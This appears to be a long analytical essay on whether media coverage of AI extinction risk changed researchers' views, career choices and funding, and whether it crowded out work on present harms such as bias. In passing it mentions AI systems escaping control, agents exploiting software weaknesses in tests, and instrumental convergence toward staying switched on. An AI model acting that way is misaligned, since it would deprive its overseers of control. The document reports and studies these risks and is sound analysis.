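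In 2022, AI Impacts invited only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to take its survey, and in 2023 it added four more publication venues. The change matters less than it might because 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the other respondents.

Dropouts are a more serious problem. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about good and bad outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were the least worried, the 48% who gave disaster at least a 10% chance was too high, and the real fall to 38% in 2023 was smaller. But dropouts could explain the whole fall only in an extreme case, where no more than about 12 of the 179 missing people would have answered 10% or higher. So the share of seriously worried researchers probably fell somewhat during the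 year of the extinction statement.

The question's wording could also hide a rise in support for safety research. Respondents said how much society should prioritise it "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and that baseline was higher in October 2023 than in 2022. By then Britain had committed public money to the subject and AI companies were talking about it constantly. The share of researchers asking for "more" could therefore stay at 70% even as support grew.

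Together, the survey waves suggest that the 2023 coverage did not have a large effect on researchers' stated priorities, though it may have had a small one. They provide little evidence about its effect on governments, funders or people who had not yet published a paper.

### From a pause to "pacing"

Outsiders and academics had been prominent in the campaigns of 2015 and 2023, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but did not ask for a pause.

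The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also signed and links the letter to a recent security scare.

Some signatories gave reasons, mostly about the technology. Dawn Song, who works on evaluating AI, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan, after a decade in the field, wrote that the speed of progress still surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. People who sign a public letter choose reasons that sound respectable, so they might not mention being frightened by a news story. Even so, these signatories work with AI systems before journalists hear about them, and headlines are unlikely to be their main source.

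Schulman gave a different reason for signing, writing that it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. If so, a letter is useful because it shows each worried employee that a thousand others are worried too, and press coverage spreads that information further.

The panic of September 2026 followed six weeks later, and it too began inside the industry. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reported that departing Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon thought the industry hadn't absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of the race to superintelligence. Coxon wrote in one post of a thread that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express their fear in private. That post reached 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

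Within two days, Zeteo had collected warnings from nine AI experts and credited Coxon with prompting people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was among those who backed him and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown.

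If Coxon is right about what his colleagues say in private, the coverage made it easier for researchers who were already frightened to say so, and didn't have to frighten anyone else. Public statements that month would have shown a sharp rise in concern, while an anonymous survey might have shown hardly any change. Public statements can also overstate private concern, if researchers join in without having thought much about the risk.

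In the first survey since then, which Sandle reported in November, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions. Models also became much more capable in the three years between them, so the month of headlines may not explain the difference.

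### What experts find persuasive

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a small experiment that comes unusually close to testing how framing affects which risks practitioners prioritize. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again.

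The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Russell, an essay on technological dangers by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary WIRED news story about preventing AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario did no better than the news story. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

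Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The experiment suggests that a few pages of argument won't greatly change an expert's views, but it can't rule out a modest influence, and it didn't test the effect of a year of headlines.

Field also tested whether experts knew the vocabulary of alignment. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. These experts had lived through the 2023 coverage, but many had evidently learned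 little from it about the reasons for the alarm.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. He suspects that cartoonish public versions of the danger, such as *Terminator*, are partly to blame. One respondent named the idea that AI will turn on humans "like many movies" as the top misconception in the field.

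Learning about alignment may make people more worried about AI, but worried people are also more likely to read about alignment. The link is weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated. Part of the link probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary from their work.

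Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about risk in 2022 and, with Collin Burns, studied which safety texts machine-learning researchers found compelling. According to Field's summary, researchers preferred texts written by and for machine-learning researchers, which tend to be more technical and less philosophical. Extinction headlines and *Superintelligence* have none of these qualities. But the book reached Musk, who had money to give, and it may have persuaded funders like him even if researchers responded more to technical papers.

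*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, presented the subject as a set of engineering faults, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman, three of its six authors, were among the people warning about AI in 2026. They were already working on the problem in 2016, so the headlines of 2023 can't have drawn them to it.

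### An evening at Harvard

A live talk can change people's views, though perhaps not those of the people most relevant here. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked its own questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who responded both times.

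The median rose from around 50% to around 70%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer at all. The less people had known about the subject beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

| How much they knew beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
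| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. The theory of need for orientation predicts this, since people who know little about a subject need guidance most.

There are plenty of reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped to run the study. The "experts" were self-described, and the drop in two people's estimates could be chance. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Kestin and Soares measured opinions minutes after the event, so nobody knows what the newcomers thought a month later.

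### Routes into alignment work

Alignment researchers' accounts of how they entered the field can't show on their own whether news coverage influenced that choice, because they leave out people who took another path. Suppose 60 of 100 alignment researchers say they first heard of the field from a news story. If 60 of 100 computer-vision researchers had read the same story and carried on with computer vision, the story may not have influenced the alignment researchers' choice.

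Memory adds a further bias. Researchers may forget the article that led them to a book, because a book or a friend makes a better story than a headline. Trippenbach and colleagues are unusual in crediting warnings of mortal danger with moving them to act, and their campaign is political rather than technical.

The waves of the AI Impacts survey suggest that the coverage drew in few people. In October 2023, after months of extinction stories, only 10.3% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and many of those probably had the interest already. But if a year of headlines persuaded one researcher in a hundred to change topic, the shift would be too small for a survey of this size to detect, yet certainly noticeable in a field that began with 37 small grants.

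Students are easier to influence than established scientists and are already choosing what to work on, but even they aren't uniformly alarmed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked about the extinction statement in 2024 agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters the year before.

Colleagues and money probably influence the decision to work on alignment more than headlines do. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which pays people to try the work alongside others who do it. Such a programme gives people with a vague worry about AI a job addressing it, whatever caused the worry. Limited funding also restricts what publicity can achieve. About seven in eight of the teams that applied for a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015 did not get one, so a few hundred more applicants would not have increased the number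 of funded projects.

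## Whether attention to one risk displaces work on others

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute could fund only one team in eight. When funding is that limited, a grant for work on one risk can leave a team studying another without funding. Critics of extinction talk make a similar complaint about attention, arguing that the headlines and time given to a hypothetical catastrophe come at the expense of people whom AI is already harming.

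The complaint is that attention or money for one risk crowds out other risks, reducing what they would otherwise have received. The opposite effect is amplification, in which alarm about one risk brings attention or money to a related concern. Either could happen among newspaper readers without happening among researchers or funders, so evidence about one group may not apply to another.

### The argument that doom crowds out present harms

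In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies, because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial to criticise it.

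Many others have warned that apocalyptic AI scenarios distract from present risks. After Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in spring 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who also blame reporters for inviting doomsayers to speak. Britain's House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

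In *Whose Safety?*, the most recent version of this claim, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that "AI safety" has overshadowed AI ethics and moved political attention away from harms to the public, especially to Black people. They point out that some people who warn of extinction rank present harms lower. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

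Applied to research, the argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Attention is limited, so more of it for one AI risk means less for another.
2. Stories about existential risk take a growing share of it.
3. Practitioners, or the people who fund them, follow the coverage.
4. Work on present harms therefore loses people and money that it would otherwise have had.

The words "would otherwise have had" are the hardest part to test, because nobody can observe the years since 2023 without the extinction headlines.

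Even if all four claims are true, the displacement might be justified. Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation as a crude benchmark. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price thinks the acceptable risk for a technology that could end the species should be lower still. Much of the disagreement over distraction is therefore about how large the risk is. Someone who accepts Price's reasoning and puts the chance of extinction at 5% will probably want some researchers to switch to the problem, while someone who considers the chance negligible will see every switch as a waste.

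### Is there room in the news for both?

A newscast has only one lead story. On one evening in September 2026, all three American networks led with the risk of extinction from AI, so none could also lead with a story about biased software. Coverage of one risk can therefore crowd out coverage of another for a night.

Displacement is less clear over several years because the total amount of AI coverage isn't fixed. AI now appears in about a tenth of all news stories, and some of that space probably came from subjects unrelated to AI. A story about extinction may have replaced one about an election rather than one about facial recognition. The content analyses also found that, at least until autumn 2024, everyday harms such as inequality and fraud got far more articles than extinction.

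In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the argument, as it appears in the popular media, that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms, and found most of it unsupported. Some critics say that talk of doom attracts investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Legislators also continued to address present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

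One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The team concedes that some trade-offs exist. Removing toxic and biased text from training data, for instance, makes sense for someone worried about discrimination but might do little against an AI system that escapes control. Their examples mostly concern politicians and companies, and don't show what researchers chose to study.

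### What people worried about after reading doom headlines

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on readers directly in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

| Experiment | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
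|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood, impact |

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and the opening text of their articles in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in the subject they read about. One group saw five items about existential risk, another five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

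Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined likelihood with capability, so they added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

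The existential headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings, compared with the control group:

| Question about immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Clear of chance after correction? |
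|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because the team preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look true by chance even if none were.

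Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. The one decrease, a fall of 0.42 in how significant people thought immediate harms would be, is what the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Chance is the most likely explanation, though the wording of the paper's title is slightly stronger than this result supports.

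Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the two about equal in impact. This suggests many of them weren't comparing the outcomes when they answered, so the impact question may be the least informative of the three.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had dropped it more than a year earlier. He noted that they had tested distraction in people's opinions but not among the campaigners who influence policy. He thought events had not supported the worry about campaigners either.

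### From a reader's opinion to a funder's budget

A one-off experiment on the public can't establish what researchers and funders do. Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, whereas a researcher chooses a topic after years of reading, talking to colleagues and looking for money. Severin Field's small experiment did study AI experts, but none of the statements they rated concerned present harms.

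The rating scales are a further problem because respondents can raise their rating of one concern without lowering another. Suppose a programme officer at a foundation has $10 million to spend on AI research. She first rates her concern about biased software at 9 out of 10 and her concern about loss of control at 5, and gives $8 million to work on bias. After months of extinction headlines, she rates them 9 and 8 and splits the money evenly. Her concern about bias hasn't fallen, so her answers to Hoes and Gilardi's questions would show no distraction, but research on bias gets $3 million less.

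The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on institutions, funding, expertise and regulators an open question. Public opinion may have little influence on those institutions anyway. The political research that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on suggests that elites and institutions largely decide policy when the public doesn't see an issue as important.

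Grant records are more direct evidence, and the few available ones don't show a loss of funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's headlines about AI causing human extinction, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute also rose. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

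These are only a few grants, and foundations may have planned the August ones before the headlines. The critics' warnings about distraction may even have helped raise the money. But people who argue that extinction coverage crowds out work on other risks overlook that a funder can respond to the coverage by giving more to that work.

### Papers on safety and ethics since 2020

Published papers are the best available measure of what practitioners prioritize in practice. Silva and Oduro counted 69,290 main papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes. "Safety" meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. "Ethics" meant harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The other two classes were reliability and explanation,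 and general machine learning.

Suppose a department has ten doctoral students, nine studying ethics and one studying safety, and five years later it has 20 studying each. The number of ethics students has more than doubled, but their share of the total has dropped from 90% to 50%. A professor could use the first figure to argue that ethics is thriving or the second to argue that it has collapsed, but you can't tell from either whether there would have been 20 ethics students, or 30, if nobody had started a safety group.

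The real figures closely resemble this:

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% | |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% | |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics combined | 90% | 49% | |

Safety overtook ethics, which fits the complaint that safety now dominates, but ethics also grew faster than the conferences as a whole. There were 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, compared with about 920 if ethics had only kept its 2020 share of all papers. Judging only from the totals, safety's extra share came from other kinds of AI research.

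The totals don't show whether ethics research would have grown even faster alone. One comparison gives the critics some support. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that the number of papers on "responsible AI", a broad label that covers fairness and privacy, rose 28.8% at leading conferences, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. At Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, the number of papers of all kinds rose 35% over the same year. Responsible AI may therefore have grown slightly more slowly than the field as a whole in the year after the extinction statement. The two counts cover different sets of conferences, though, and one year is a short time for research to respond.

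Work on present harms has been expanding in businesses, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that jobs in AI governance grew by 17% in 2025 and that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. Budget was still a barrier for 48% of businesses, and the influence they named most often was European privacy law, which is largely unrelated to extinction risk.

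None of this shows that headlines caused the growth in safety papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that research on value alignment began in earnest around 2015. Elon Musk made his grants that year, after the first wave of doom coverage, but deep learning was also progressing rapidly. Commercial demand is another likely cause. Papers on "preference alignment", which trains models to give the answers people prefer, passed 200 a year by 2025, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). Companies need this technique to sell a pleasant chatbot, whether or not their staff worry about extinction.

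### Two communities that rarely write together

In December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller published *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which presents what they describe as the first large-scale quantitative evidence of a split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to remove papers that were about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

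Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Of these collaborations, 83.1% stayed within either safety or ethics. Contact between the two fields depended on a few people, with 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers passing through the best-connected 1% of authors.

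Some details make the split look less severe. In the network, 51% of authors count as mixed because their papers contain terms from both lists, so the clearest separation is between the specialists at either end. Five steps along the network connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with randomly shuffled labels. But five steps connected only 15.0% of pairs of *ethics* researchers, so some of the distance arises because ethics is a scattered field.

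Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom, but not whether either group lost anything to the other, so the separation they found is not by itself evidence of displacement. Two fields can be separate while both grow, as safety and ethics have, or work closely together while one takes funding from the other.

Separation could still make displacement easier. If the two groups have different conferences, funders and reviewers, a funder that moves from one to the other takes its money out of reach of the first group's researchers. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the distraction argument is itself one of the tensions behind the separation, since people who believe a neighbouring field is harming their own have little reason to collaborate with it.

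Their data could support a much better test of displacement. Someone could follow the authors who published on ethics before 2023 and count how many had switched to safety by 2025, how many had moved in the opposite direction, and which field newcomers joined. A large one-way flow from ethics to safety would be evidence for the critics, though it wouldn't show whether people switched because of headlines, jobs or curiosity.

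### What safety papers study

People who make the crowding-out argument often equate safety research with fear of extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers they found through influential safety papers, and narrowed the 2,783 candidates to 383, which they sorted by the type of risk addressed.

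The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, which means keeping a system accurate when its data contain errors or unusual cases. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a model made a decision. Misaligned goals came under "lack of control enforcement", in the middle of the list. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed extinction or malevolent superintelligence.

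Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is a continuation of ordinary engineering, like the work that keeps aircraft reliable. They worry that equating it with existential risk drives away researchers and creates resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions of extinction. If they are right, people who frame AI as an extinction threat could reduce the safety work they want to encourage.

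Their search method partly determined what they found. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics. The search ended on 1 November 2023, too early to capture most research that the 2023 headlines could have prompted. It also largely left out preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Silva and Oduro put most work on robustness in a separate reliability class, so the 38-fold growth they found is in research closer to alignment.

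The critics' best evidence comes from the topics that newer research covers. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted, but in only 11% of the safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The definitions explain part of this gap, because a paper mainly about discrimination would count as ethics. But a safety paper on filters that block harmful requests, for example, could easily mention whose speech the filters block by mistake, and hardly any abstracts do.

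Silva and Oduro think the effect begins with company rules. AI developers publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities would make them stop or add safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and contain no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's mention it. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests influence which research can get funding. Ethics research could then lose influence on the companies that build AI even while it keeps growing at its own conferences. The paper counts fit this account but don't show whether the frameworks influence funding.

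### Has anything crowded out alignment?

People who fear extinction sometimes make the reverse complaint, that attention to jobs, weapons, competition with China or present harms takes people and money from alignment. Safety research grew from 34 papers to 1,282, so a large loss seems unlikely. As with ethics, though, we can't tell from this growth how much alignment research there would have been without the competing concerns, and "safety" covers more than alignment. If a funder set up a safety programme and spent all its money on spam-resistant chatbots, the safety count would rise without any new alignment research.

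Attention to jobs and weapons is the least likely to have displaced work on alignment. AI companies' labour research mostly employs economists, who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. The weapons debate mostly led researchers to refuse certain work, which takes no effort away from alignment.

The complaint that attention to extinction risk displaces work on present harms has more support in politics than in research. International AI summits concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but at the Paris summit in February 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, welcomes this shift because resources are increasingly limited, and recommends that policymakers and AI researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Its author takes the existential threat seriously and wants policymakers to understand it, but openly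 argues that work on other risks should displace work on extinction.

National competition may be the strongest rival for attention. When Newsom vetoed the California bill on catastrophic risks, he cited the competitive global market in AI among his reasons. The *Nature* editors had argued that doomsday talk fuels the race between nations. Competition could draw attention away from catastrophic risks even as talk of those risks fuels competition, since governments may not want their rivals to be first to build a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world.

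### The institutes that lost the word "safety"

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had announced in late 2023 to test advanced AI. The change seems to show one concern replacing another, though it is less clear which concern was replaced.

The UK's AI Safety Institute served as secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. On 14 February, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

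That announcement gave less priority to bias and more to other present harms, such as fraud. Alignment research did not obviously lose support. In July 2025 the institute, whose new name no longer mentions safety, launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. That is more than twice what the Future of Life Institute handed out in 2015.

WIRED reported in March 2025 that the US government had sent the American institute's research partners a new agreement, which dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would also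 assess rival countries' AI systems.

Safety and ethics therefore lost official favour together in Washington. News coverage probably wasn't the main cause, since a new president had taken office in January 2025 promising to remove limits on AI development. The move may have discouraged researchers who depended on government partnerships, but we can't tell from a new name and a new agreement what the staff worked on afterwards. Their publications and job advertisements would be better evidence.

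Elsewhere the idea has spread. Stanford HAI reports that more countries now have government-backed institutes for AI safety or security.

### How one worry can help another

The American case suggests that concerns about different AI risks can gain and lose political support together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued months after the extinction statement, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. If extinction headlines had pushed present harms off the agenda, the order would probably have neglected them. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, a loss both for people worried about extinction and for those focused on present harms.

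Current harms from AI and existential risks may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse, even without a superintelligent machine. Suppose that AI-generated lies leave a country's voters unable to agree on basic facts, and a pandemic or a nuclear crisis follows. The government will handle the crisis badly because nobody believes it. On this view, a researcher who works on misinformation is also working on existential risk. The paper proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect, and a critic could reply that almost any social problem would count as an existential risk factor by this reasoning.

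Safety and ethics research also share methods. Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers study the internal workings of models to look for dangerous aims, and that ethics researchers need similar tools to learn why a system refused somebody a loan. Both groups also have to work out how people can supervise machines reliably. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), argue for taking both kinds of risk seriously, as does Price. Price adds that governments will have to regulate both, and that a divided community will use its limited time and money less efficiently.

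Some trade-offs are in the systems themselves, so cooperation won't remove every conflict. Stanford HAI reports recent experiments in which training a model to do better on one goal consistently made it worse on others. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness, and improving safety reduced accuracy. An engineering team that worries about every risk can still have to choose between versions of a model with different trade-offs.
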